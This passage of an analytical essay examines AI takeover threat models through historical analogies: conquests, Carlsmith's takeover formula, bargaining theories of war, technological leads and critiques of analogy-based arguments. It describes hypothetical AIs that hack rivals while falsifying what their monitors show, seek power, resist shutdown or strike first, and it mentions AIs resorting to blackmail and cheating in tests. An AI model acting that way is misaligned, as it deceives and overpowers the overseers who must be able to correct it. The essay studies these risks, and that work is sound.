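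One forum writer models the danger on Stuxnet rather than Skynet, the computer that wages open war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Stuxnet was a computer worm, discovered in 2010, that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant while the operators' screens showed everything as normal. In the writer's scenario, a company relies on an AI adviser that it doesn't fully understand and keeps secret to protect its lead over competitors. The AI hacks the competitors' systems and makes them serve it. Rival countries then automate their factories and armies for fear of falling behind, but by then the AI controls what their monitoring systems show.

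The writer thinks replacing human labour would be the hardest part of the plan, because an AI that killed everyone too soon would lose its electricity. People would have commercial reasons to help with this. One reader objected that the danger in this scenario comes from the factories, weapons and laboratories the AI controls, so people could stay safe by keeping control of them. That precaution is sensible, but competing companies and armies would have to give up some of the benefits of automation. The scenario also requires every security team to miss the same intruder for years, which becomes less likely with each additional team unless they all use the same compromised tools.

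### An opponent with advance warning

Unlike Atahualpa, people have had decades of warnings about a possible takeover, and they can prepare by testing AI systems, restricting access and practising how to shut them down. This is an advantage, but Moctezuma had good reports about the Spaniards and was still defeated. Many people today don't believe the warnings, and those who do disagree about what to do. AIs can also learn from the warnings, since they train on much of what people have published.

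In "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the Spanish conquest to illustrate that people can know an attack may come without knowing what form it will take. People who had never seen a gun could not have planned for one when Spanish ships appeared. A superintelligence might likewise use technology that nobody had thought to defend against. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair".

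The Mexica, however, soon adapted to guns and horses and still lost, so surprise only partly explains their defeat. The comparison is a fair answer to someone who demands an exact plan of attack before taking the danger seriously, but it is not evidence that the necessary inventions exist or that an AI could build them unnoticed.

### Would an AI want power?

Cortés wanted gold, land and honour. An AI with all his advantages would pose this kind of threat only if it had some reason to use them. LeCun argues that people want to dominate because they evolved as social animals, and that intelligence alone does not produce this desire. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly thinks that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of a domineering man onto intelligence. They are right that intelligence can exist without a desire to dominate, as the chess program Leela plays far better than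 any human but has no goals outside the game.

The usual reply is that power helps with almost any goal. Bostrom and others developed this argument, and Goldstein later gave a short version of it. Whatever an AI wants to achieve, it will generally do better with more resources and freedom to act, and worse if somebody switches it off. It could therefore seek power without enjoying it, much as Cortés wanted Mexico partly for its gold.

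That reply moves quickly from "power would be useful" to "the AI would try to take over". Joe Carlsmith sets out what else would have to be true. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them and keep to them, and it must recognise takeover as one of its options. It must also care about results in the world over a long enough period. An AI that only wants to bring someone coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes five years.

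Takeover must also look better to the AI than its other options. Carlsmith lists five things that matter here, which we can combine in a rough formula. An attempt is worthwhile for the AI if

p × (T − I) + (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds, T is how much the AI values the world after a takeover, and I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, such as lying or killing. F is the value of a failed attempt, and B is the value of the best result it could get without attempting a takeover.

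For example, suppose T is 100, I is 10, F is −100 and B is 50. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 79%. If people treat the AI better, so that B rises to 80, the chance must be above 95%. If B stays at 50 but I rises to 50 because the AI strongly dislikes lying and killing, the attempt isn't worthwhile even if success is certain. Nobody can measure these values in a real system, but the example shows that developers can reduce the danger in several ways.

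Carlsmith mainly criticizes the older arguments for assuming that an AI could take over easily, almost certainly and in many different ways. If an AI is almost certain to succeed, the consequences of failure hardly matter to its decision, and even a small gain may be enough reason to try. Bostrom, for example, imagines an AI whose only task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. An AI trained not to lie might also find a way to take over that didn't count as lying by its own definition, if it had many ways to choose from. Developers could more easily block every route if there were only a few.

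This criticism applies especially to the conquest analogy. Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors to show that a moderate advantage can be enough, but an AI with only a moderate advantage would have to take the risk of failure seriously. Cortés accepted great risks partly because he was already a rebel and might face arrest if he went home. An AI that expected its developers to delete it might likewise have little to lose.

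### War as a failed bargain

People who want conflicting things usually settle their differences without violence. Political scientists used to explain wars mainly by motive. David Lake gave the example of Hitler's desire for territory in an interview with IGCC, a research institute at the University of California. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes a newer theory, in which war is a failure of bargaining. On this view, conflicting goals explain why two sides disagree, but not why they fight instead of making a deal.

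Goldstein applies this theory to AI. Suppose that two sides are dividing resources worth 1 in total. Side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the resources. The winner takes whatever is left, so the expected results of war are:

A: p × (1 − d)

B: (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If two sides each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting. Any split that gives each side between 40% and 60% is therefore at least as good as war for both. Some such deal always exists if the two sides agree about their chances and trust each other to keep it.

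The two sides may disagree about their chances of winning. If each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 0.56 from war, and no deal can give both that much. Goldstein thinks mistakes like this are especially likely with AI. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, nobody has fought a war against AI before, and developers can't fully explain how their systems reach decisions. Some people may also assume that an AI could never be a real opponent.

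Trust is harder when the balance of power is changing. Suppose people have a 70% chance of defeating an AI this year but only a 10% chance next year. The two sides have resources worth 1 to divide each year, and a war now would destroy a fifth of both years' resources. People can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 from fighting now. If they wait, the AI will have to offer them only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 next year, so even if it gives them everything this year, they end up with 1.08. They would therefore do better to attack now, and an AI that foresaw this might strike first, although a deal that both sides kept would leave both better off.

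Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attempt to prevent such a shift. AI could become stronger much faster than a country can, particularly if it improved itself. An off-switch raises the same problem, because an AI that accepted one would become weaker and might then have to accept worse terms. Tlaxcala faced a similar problem after it helped the Spaniards win, because it had little power to enforce their promises.

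Once a war begins, the two sides may also find it hard to limit. Goldstein gives payoffs of 0.4 to each side if both hold back and 0.1 to each if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies can often rely on obvious limits, such as a river, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. An AI might have no civilians or cities of its own to protect, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

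Goldstein's analysis covers AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. A vastly stronger AI might lose so little by fighting that it had no reason to bargain. For the period before AIs become that strong, he recommends better tests of what they can do, limits on how fast they improve, trade with them, and perhaps property rights, votes or even a territory of their own. Some of these measures work against each other. Land and money would give an AI more to lose in a war, but they would also give it the independent base it now lacks.

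## When does a technological lead bring dominance?

Applying Goldstein's theory of war as failed bargaining requires an estimate of each side's chance of winning. People who expect an AI to win easily are usually thinking of a technological lead, the time by which one side's technology is ahead of the other's. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Aschenbrenner's main precedent is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition destroyed much of the Iraqi army and lost very few of its own soldiers.

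Other armies with better weapons have lost battles or whole wars. The table lists some of these defeats alongside the famous victories. The figures are rounded, and most of those for the less well-armed side are rough estimates.

| War or battle | Better-armed side | Other side | Deaths, better-armed side | Deaths, other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Opium War, 1839–42 | 19,000 British and Indian soldiers and sailors | 200,000 Chinese soldiers, widely scattered | 70 in battle, many more from disease | 3,000 or more | China ceded Hong Kong and opened five ports |
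| Isandlwana, 1879 | 1,800 British and African troops | 20,000 Zulus | 1,300 | 1,000–2,500 | Zulu victory, but Britain won the war that July |
| Adwa, 1896 | 17,700 Italian and Eritrean troops | 100,000 Ethiopians | 6,000 | 4,000–7,000 | Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops | 50,000 Sudanese | 48 | 11,000 | Britain ruled Sudan, nominally with Egypt, until 1956 |
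| Gulf War, 1991 | 800,000 coalition troops | Several hundred thousand Iraqis | 240 in combat | Perhaps 20,000–50,000, though some estimates are lower | Iraq left Kuwait, but its ruler stayed in power |
| Vietnam, 1965–75 | 543,000 Americans at the peak, with South Vietnamese allies | Several hundred thousand North Vietnamese and guerrillas | 58,000 Americans and perhaps 250,000 allies | Up to 1.1 million | North Vietnam took the South |
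| Afghanistan, 2001–21 | 140,000 foreign troops at the peak, with Afghan allies | Tens of thousands of Taliban | 3,600 foreign soldiers and over 65,000 Afghan allies | Over 50,000 | The Taliban returned to power |

### Where the weapons work

The historian Daniel Headrick argues in *Power over Peoples* (2010) that a technology gives power in particular environments, so a people can dominate one place and fail in another with the same equipment. In the First Opium War, Britain already had the stronger navy, but China's government could tolerate losses along the coast. Steamers let Britain attack inland by towing warships up rivers. The iron-hulled steamer *Nemesis* could float in about five feet of water. In 1842 the British went up the Yangtze and seized the city where the river meets the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, and China made peace within weeks.

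Malaria was the main obstacle to European conquest in tropical Africa. In 1832, British steamers went up the Niger, and 39 of the 48 Europeans aboard died. Another steamer spent months on the river in 1854, and all twelve Europeans aboard survived because they took quinine every day. Europeans had long had better guns than their African opponents, but they could conquer little of the interior until they could survive there.

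Sudan is a good test of Headrick's argument because the same enemy beat one modern army and lost to another. In 1883 the followers of the Mahdi, a Sudanese religious leader, wiped out an Egyptian force of about 10,000 men under a British officer, William Hicks. Hicks's men had modern rifles and artillery, but they marched into dry country and ran short of water. Before defeating the Mahdi's followers at Omdurman, the British commander, Herbert Kitchener, spent more than two years moving slowly up the Nile and had a railway built across 230 miles of desert. His army then won in a few hours, using machine guns on open ground against men who charged in daylight.

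By the same reasoning, an AI's lead would matter most where its opponents depended on computers, as banks and telephone networks do. It would matter less where someone had to dig, carry or repair things, at least until the AI had machines or people to do that.

### Numbers and skill

The engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how far better weapons can make up for smaller numbers. If every soldier on each side can shoot at every soldier on the other, then

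fighting strength = effectiveness of each soldier × (number of soldiers)²

A larger force fires more shots and also divides the enemy's fire among more targets, so its strength grows with the square of its numbers. A force outnumbered two to one therefore needs soldiers four times as effective to match its opponent. By this rule, Kitchener's men at Omdurman had to be about 4 times as effective as their opponents, the Italians at Adwa about 32 times and the British at Isandlwana over 120 times. The rule suits rifles better than spears, which reach only the nearest enemy, but it shows that the better-armed side needed much more from its weapons at Adwa and Isandlwana, where it lost, than at Omdurman.

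Rifles alone can't explain why the British lost at Isandlwana but not at Rorke's Drift, a few miles away, later the same day. About 150 British and colonial soldiers at Rorke's Drift, with the same rifles, held off 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus through the night and lost 17 men. They fought from behind walls of grain bags and biscuit boxes, so only a few Zulus could reach them at a time. At Isandlwana, the commander had taken half his force away to look for the Zulu army, nobody had fortified the camp, and the remaining soldiers stood in a thin line that was far too long.

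In "Victory Misunderstood" (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that technology magnifies differences in skill. He asks why the coalition in the Gulf War lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Better equipment can't fully explain this, because American marines in tanks from the 1960s had similarly light losses. Iraqi soldiers had often failed to post lookouts, and they had piled sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them in, which neither hid the tanks nor stopped shells. Thermal sights let the Americans see through dust and darkness and exploit these mistakes from a distance. In one engagement, an American troop with nine tanks destroyed about 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes without losing any.

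In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle extends the argument to the whole twentieth century. He argues that armies that know how to use cover, spread out and combine different weapons can survive against much better technology, while those that don't suffer more with every improvement in their enemy's weapons. If he is right, the Gulf War shows what a technological lead of one or two decades does to a badly trained army, but is a poor guide to what it would do to a competent one. A superintelligence might have greater skill as well as better weapons, and people defending against it might make mistakes like the Iraqis', such as leaving known flaws in their software unfixed. But people can correct such mistakes without closing the technological gap.

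At Adwa the technological gap had nearly closed, because Emperor Menelik of Ethiopia had spent years buying rifles from European dealers and governments, including Italy's. The Italians still had an advantage only in training and artillery, and they lost most of it when their brigades advanced at night with a bad map and became separated.

### Winning battles and governing afterwards

The United States drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001 and took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003. About 140 Americans died in the invasion of Iraq, but more than 4,000 died there over the next eight years. North Vietnam won its war without ever destroying a large American army. In 1975 a North Vietnamese officer agreed with the American colonel Harry Summers that North Vietnam had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield, but said this was irrelevant.

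A reader of one of Kokotajlo's essays distinguished three kinds of victory by how the winner expects to get obedience. The winner can destroy the enemy's ability to fight, then leave. It can keep the enemy's government and give orders through it, as the United States did with Japan in 1945 and Pizarro did with captive emperors. Or it can replace the government, and then it must win over or defeat people town by town. The reader thought that American wars since Vietnam had mostly been of the last kind, and that better weapons do little to build a state.

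Military planners often cite a ratio of 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, which would have meant about 600,000 for Afghanistan. Foreign troops there numbered less than a quarter of that at their peak, and many of the Afghan soldiers and police on the payroll did not exist. In 1861, Britain ruled India with only about 125,000 Britons there, or one for every 2,000 Indians, because most of its soldiers and officials in India were Indian.

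Kokotajlo expects technology to make occupation much easier. In 2020 he listed weapons that a side with a twenty-year lead might have, because he thought AI systems no cleverer than human engineers could produce such a lead by working faster. His list included rifles that aim themselves, cheap reusable rockets and swarms of exploding drones. At $10,000 each, a thousand drones would cost about as much as one tank. But he considered better surveillance and command more important than everything else combined. He thought cameras that tracked all movement would make insurgency impossible in the areas that mattered.

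The evidence so far doesn't support so strong a claim. In March 2002 American forces used every available sensor to search a valley in eastern Afghanistan about ten kilometres across. Biddle found that they had detected fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions before their soldiers came into contact with them. Sensors have improved since then, and an AI could watch far more video than any staff of analysts. It could also staff an occupier's offices with copies of itself, but it would still need people or machines on the ground to deal with residents in person.

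Kokotajlo was right about drones, which by 2025 were causing about 70% of casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine, according to a senior Ukrainian lawmaker. Some cost less than $1,000. But both sides have drones, so neither has won the war with them. When one reader objected that forecasts made in 2000 about war in 2020 had mostly failed, Kokotajlo suggested that such forecasts often predict the right technology but the wrong date. In any case, he expects an AI to take over mainly through diplomacy, not weapons.

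### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. During those four years, the United States had the world's largest economy and a monopoly on the most powerful weapon. The Soviet Union still tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for eleven months, and by August 1949 the Communists had almost won the civil war in China.

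One reason was that the United States had so few bombs. It had nine in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in July 1948. None was ready for use, since a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about thirty aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or keep its army out of western Europe.

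Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage, debated this case. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities at once and replacing the bombs quickly. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would probably have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. The committee's estimate supports the second reader's view. But the American stockpile was growing fast by 1949, and a monopoly lasting ten years instead of four might have been decisive.

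The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for attacking the Soviet Union or threatening to, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it because the United States and its allies could outvote him in the United Nations. The bomb was also hard to use in bargaining. In 1957 Henry Kissinger, then a scholar at Harvard, argued that threats of all-out nuclear war were not a believable answer to limited challenges. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, returns to his argument in discussing the rivalry between the United States and China over AI.

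Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, and asks why it did not use it to set up what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. His reasons mostly explain why it might have been unwilling. An atomic war would have done enormous moral and human harm. Governments rarely gamble everything they have, and they often follow rules instead of calculating what would benefit them most. Conspirators also have to fear each other, because if 60 people out of 100 seize power together, 35 of the 60 might then exclude the other 25.

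Bostrom argues that most of these restraints might not apply to an AI. Suppose an AI controlled 30% of the world's resources and valued resources in strict proportion to their quantity. It would prefer a 50% chance of controlling everything to keeping its 30%, even if failure meant losing everything. No sane government would accept that bet. If the AI was also a single agent, it would not have to worry about fellow conspirators.

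His argument explains why an AI might try where the Americans didn't, but it doesn't remove the committee's doubt that trying would have worked. Even a weapon that nobody else had took years to produce in quantity, and an AI with a design for a better one would face the same wait unless it could also build factories much faster.

### How long leads last

Bostrom collected the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union in six technologies that both considered strategically important.

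| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

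The dates depend on which achievements count. The Soviet Union tested a weaker kind of fusion bomb in 1953, and the first American in space did not orbit the Earth, as Yuri Gagarin had. Still, Bostrom's conclusion that such gaps run from a few months to a few years seems fair. He adds that older gaps were much longer. China, for example, kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years. Secrecy can also hide a lead completely, as when British government cryptographers worked out the main ideas of modern encryption several years before academics published them in the 1970s.

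How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI improves during that time. Bostrom imagines two AI projects, one six months behind the other. Each needs nine months to get from roughly human ability to the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself, then only three more to become a strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months away from the fast phase, so a lead that was equal to six months of slow progress has become an enormous difference in ability. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise expects that a small lead could expand rapidly once one side has automated AI research.

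### Lead and growth rate together

A simple formula separates the length of a lead from its size. If both sides' capability doubles every T months and one side is L months ahead, then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/T)

| Lead (L) | Doubling time (T) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 35 years (growth of 2% a year) | 1.5 |
| 20 years | 10 years (about 7% a year) | 4 |
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 |
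| 12 months | 4 months | 8 |
| 49 months | 4 months | 4,900 |

A twenty-year lead in an economy growing at 2% a year therefore gives a much smaller advantage than a one-year lead in a field that doubles every four months. The last row applies the American lead in atomic bombs to that faster field. The formula assumes both sides keep the same constant doubling time. If the leader enters a faster phase first, as in Bostrom's example, the ratio grows larger than the formula gives.

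Kokotajlo relied on a similar idea in a 2019 essay about a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms the world the way the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He used the chess rating system to compare countries across time, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, giving it a 91% chance of victory. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, he reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a world that changed 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to dominate such a world.

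One reader doubted the German example, arguing that the tanks of 1939 needed fuel and steel that the industries of 1910 could not have supplied, so they would have stopped once they ran out of fuel. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have conquered western Europe first and used the industry there, but then conceded that the reader might be right. The reader added that American forces in 2001 had weapons roughly thirty years ahead of those they met in Afghanistan.

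Grace objected that the thirty-year figure came from great powers, which were already a large part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés had started with a similar fraction of Mexico. That is a reason to doubt that spending measures power, but the conquistadors grew by finding allies, so we can learn little from their success about how much their lead in technology helped.

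Kokotajlo found the worst problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 30 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 10 ideas a year. The company is three years ahead. If AI lets everyone discover ideas ten times as fast, the same 30 ideas put the company less than four months ahead.

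L has shrunk along with T, so the ratio is no greater than before. Faster growth favours the leader only if its lead in months shrinks more slowly than the doubling time. Kokotajlo compares the projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one starts three seconds ahead, it stays three seconds ahead while the distance between them grows. This is the case if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. But if 90% of the progress comes from published work, most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, and the lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

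He concluded that any one project will tend to lose its lead unless it accounts for a large share of all progress. He suggested that doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He still considers short leads dangerous, partly because the spread of secrets may not speed up as much as research does.

### The gaps between AI developers in 2026

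Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. The length of programming tasks that leading systems can complete has recently doubled about every four months. With these figures, the formula gives the leaders a twofold advantage over open models. The gap between the leading companies is harder to see because their best models have nearly equal scores on Artificial Analysis' index.

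Doubling the length of the tasks an AI system can handle may increase its power by much less or much more than a factor of two. A system that can handle eight-hour tasks instead of four-hour ones might be hardly more useful to an army. But if finding a serious flaw in a country's electricity network takes six hours of work, the eight-hour system can do it and the four-hour system probably can't. Thermal sights had a similar effect in 1991. An American tank crew that could see twice as far through a dust storm was more than twice as strong, because it could fire at an enemy that couldn't fire back. We can't calculate in advance from test results where such thresholds are.

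Public models also give an incomplete picture, because a company may use a better system internally for months before releasing it, and some open models do better on tests than in ordinary work. The estimate does show that other developers have soon acquired whatever gave the leaders their advantage.

In a contribution to Grace's guide, Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That is just over 13 doublings, or a lead of about 53 months at one doubling every four months. A company that spent 50 billion dollars a year would need a factor of 200, or a lead of about 31 months. Nobody is known to have a lead close to either figure. One reader objected that a project wouldn't have to match the whole economy if it could take control of the right small part of it, such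 as the armed forces of the main powers. Christiano doubted this, because he thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its property seized than to seize anyone else's.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that the usual argument for racing China rests on the assumption that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The historical technological gaps and current growth rates suggest that this is possible, but they don't show that a lead of a few months would be enough.

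### What shrinks a lead

Rivals can often copy an invention once they know that it works. In 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much better than its predecessors that it made them obsolete. Those included most of Britain's own battleships, so Britain lost part of its lead over its rivals. Germany launched its first ship of the same type two years later. A country without shipyards could not have built one, even with the plans. In AI, the corresponding bottleneck is advanced chips and the data centres that hold them.

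In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom concluded that when developers give away code and research, the short-term effects are mostly good but the strategic ones are complex. Openness speeds up followers, which makes dominance by one project less likely but leaves everyone less time to be careful. Theft has a similar effect, and software is easier to steal than a battleship. Soviet spies inside the American atomic programme passed on detailed designs, but the Soviet Union still needed four years after Hiroshima to build a bomb because it had to find uranium and build reactors. A thief who copied a finished AI model could run it within days, given enough chips. Kokotajlo said in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at leading AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies.

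Commercial competition also erodes technological leads. Christiano argued that a project that kept its inventions to itself would lose income to rivals that sold theirs, and in a fast-growing economy would soon be too poor to compete. Another reader noted that a company can sell the use of an AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project. These are good replies, and they suggest that a state, or a company backed by one, could keep a lead more easily than a company on its own.

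The followers could also form a coalition. By Lanchester's rule, if each of the leader's units were eight times as effective, the coalition could match the leader with about 2.8 times as many units. Kokotajlo doubts that coalitions would form, because the second to tenth most powerful countries could already defeat the first if they united, and they usually don't. He also thinks one company could spy on a large coalition more easily than the coalition could spy on it, since someone in a large group will always sell secrets. But rivals could stop the leader without matching it, by corrupting its training runs or bombing its data centres, which takes far less technology than building a superintelligence.

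Rivals would first have to know they were falling behind. After the Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. Even then, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior officials "did not believe, or did not want to believe" that the American nuclear monopoly was over. An AI breakthrough would release no such dust to detect, so a rival might learn of it only from an informant or from what the system did next.

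## Should these analogies count as evidence?

The four-question test requires checking the details of old wars and machines, which is worthwhile only if an analogy can be evidence. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay "Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies" that most analogies in the debate provide almost no information about how real AIs will behave. His ten examples include Stuart Russell's statement that building superhuman AI was "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves, Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons, and Joe Carlsmith's comparison of AI to an engineered virus.

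Barnett complains that people offer these comparisons as arguments. A vivid comparison also leaves listeners with a detailed picture of how AI will behave, even if the speaker has no such picture and wouldn't defend one. Someone with the opposite view can usually find an opposite analogy that fits about as well.

### A chimpanzee or a golden retriever?

Barnett's best example comes from a podcast in which Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult, however well you raised it. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows that training could fail, but he sees no strong reason to think it shows how likely failure is any better than the dog does.

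One reader replied that the dog is the more cherry-picked example, because people have domesticated very few species. Barnett answered that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, whereas nobody breeds chimpanzees for it. By this point they were disagreeing about how well selection works in training, which researchers can study without either analogy.

Barnett then gave his own picture of AI, which he said was not an argument. To him, the word "alien" suggests a being that shares neither our history nor our social concepts and is bent on some goal such as extermination. In his picture, AIs will instead be "born directly into our society", and developers will shape them to do work that people now do. They will share many of our concepts because they learn from human writing. They will be everywhere, helping people and even befriending hundreds of millions of them. People will inspect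 them, choose which ones to keep and engineer how they behave. Progress will come in small steps, and regulation will increase as AI's effects grow. He added that plenty could still go wrong.

One reader objected that this picture was also an analogy, with children, and carried the reassuring associations of a happy upbringing. If Barnett had begun by describing alien minds trained on many examples of manipulation, the same facts about AIs being everywhere and offering friendship would have sounded alarming. Another reader thought the picture fitted immigrants equally well. A third, who liked the alien comparison, agreed with every sentence except the claim that engineering would determine how AIs behave. So the two pictures conflict less than they seem to, and much of the disagreement is about whether developers can control what they build.

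Other readers defended analogies that make one specific point. A physics textbook can compare an electromagnetic field to a shaking string even though fields aren't made of string. Likewise, asking whether AI is more like an alien or a dog is pointless until someone says what the comparison is meant to show. One reader suggested treating analogies as weak evidence, ranked below models and base rates (how often an outcome occurs in a whole class of cases). On this view, a counter-analogy is a fair reply to an analogy, but both sides should then discuss how closely each case resembles AI. Barnett accepts analogies that explain or illustrate, but he thinks analogies can support a forecast only if someone looks for all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones.

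### Parables and evidence

Barnett later applied this criticism to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the book relies on parables instead of evidence. The chapter with the main argument includes a roughly 800-word dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an invented company and its AI but, they say, almost no empirical research. The three founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work with AI, so they have a financial interest in the question.

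The book's central analogy, which Carlsmith found sobering, compares machine learning to evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AIs motives as hard to predict as people's love of ice cream would have been. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think this is more like how a person learns. Someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

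One commenter answered that being able to adjust every connection doesn't give developers fine control, because they choose a fairly simple measure of error and a simple rule for reducing it, both of which would easily fit into DNA. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the analogy with evolution holds, because children's brains may also learn by simple rules and still pick up their parents' values. However, children start with human brains, and nobody knows how much picking up those values depends on that.

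Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could refute. When an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares say this proves little, because developers trained it to seem friendly. When an AI resorts to blackmail in a test or cheats on a programming task, they count this as evidence for their theory. The critics reply that blackmail and cheating are human vices, not signs of an alien mind. They compare distrusting a friendly AI to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone.

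That comparison is itself an analogy, and not an especially good one. People trust a colleague's cookies because they have eaten many and hardly any were poisoned, but nobody has comparable experience with superintelligences. Yudkowsky and Soares's dragon analogy is no better. They argue that if people tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because the adult dragons would roast people either way. Dragons don't exist, so the example isn't evidence about whether slow growth would give people time to make them safe. Barnett and colleagues have better evidence in OpenAI's language models, which became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as the company found and fixed problems. But that record covers only systems too weak to prevent the fixes, and it ends before the unauthorised attack by hundreds of AI agents that METR described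 in August 2026.

Two other replies have some force. One commenter pointed out that an AI's motives needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a human with far more power than everyone else would be dangerous too. Another argued that some failures may not appear until systems are very capable, so a logical argument about them can be sound without evidence from today's systems. That is true, but the argument still needs true premises, and a parable can't show that they are true.

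### A list of victories

"Precedents for the Unprecedented", an essay published in January 2026 and written with extensive help from AI, collects more parallels than most. It describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and gives historical examples of each. The section on seizing power has about twenty, including Cortés, Pizarro, the Normans, the East India Company, the Bolsheviks, Genghis Khan, rabbits in Australia, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him. The more capable side wins in nearly all of them, though Napoleon, who is also on the list, eventually lost to a large coalition.

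The author's stated aim is to show that fears about superintelligence follow patterns that have already caused serious harm, and a list of examples can do that. But the essay also contains the claim that a smarter, better organised newcomer "typically" remakes its surroundings to suit itself. That is a claim about frequency, so it depends on cases that are not on the list:

success rate = successes ÷ (successes + failures)

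A list of 20 successes doesn't show the success rate, because the list would look the same whether there were also 5 failures (a rate of 80%) or 180 (10%).

Failures are also necessary for finding causes. Suppose that there had been 200 expeditions, with these invented results:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With local allies | 18 | 90 | 17% |
| Without local allies | 2 | 90 | 2% |

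The whole table shows that expeditions with allies were almost eight times as likely to succeed as those without, but that most expeditions with allies still failed. Someone who saw only the successes, 90% of which had allies, might conclude that allies nearly guarantee victory.

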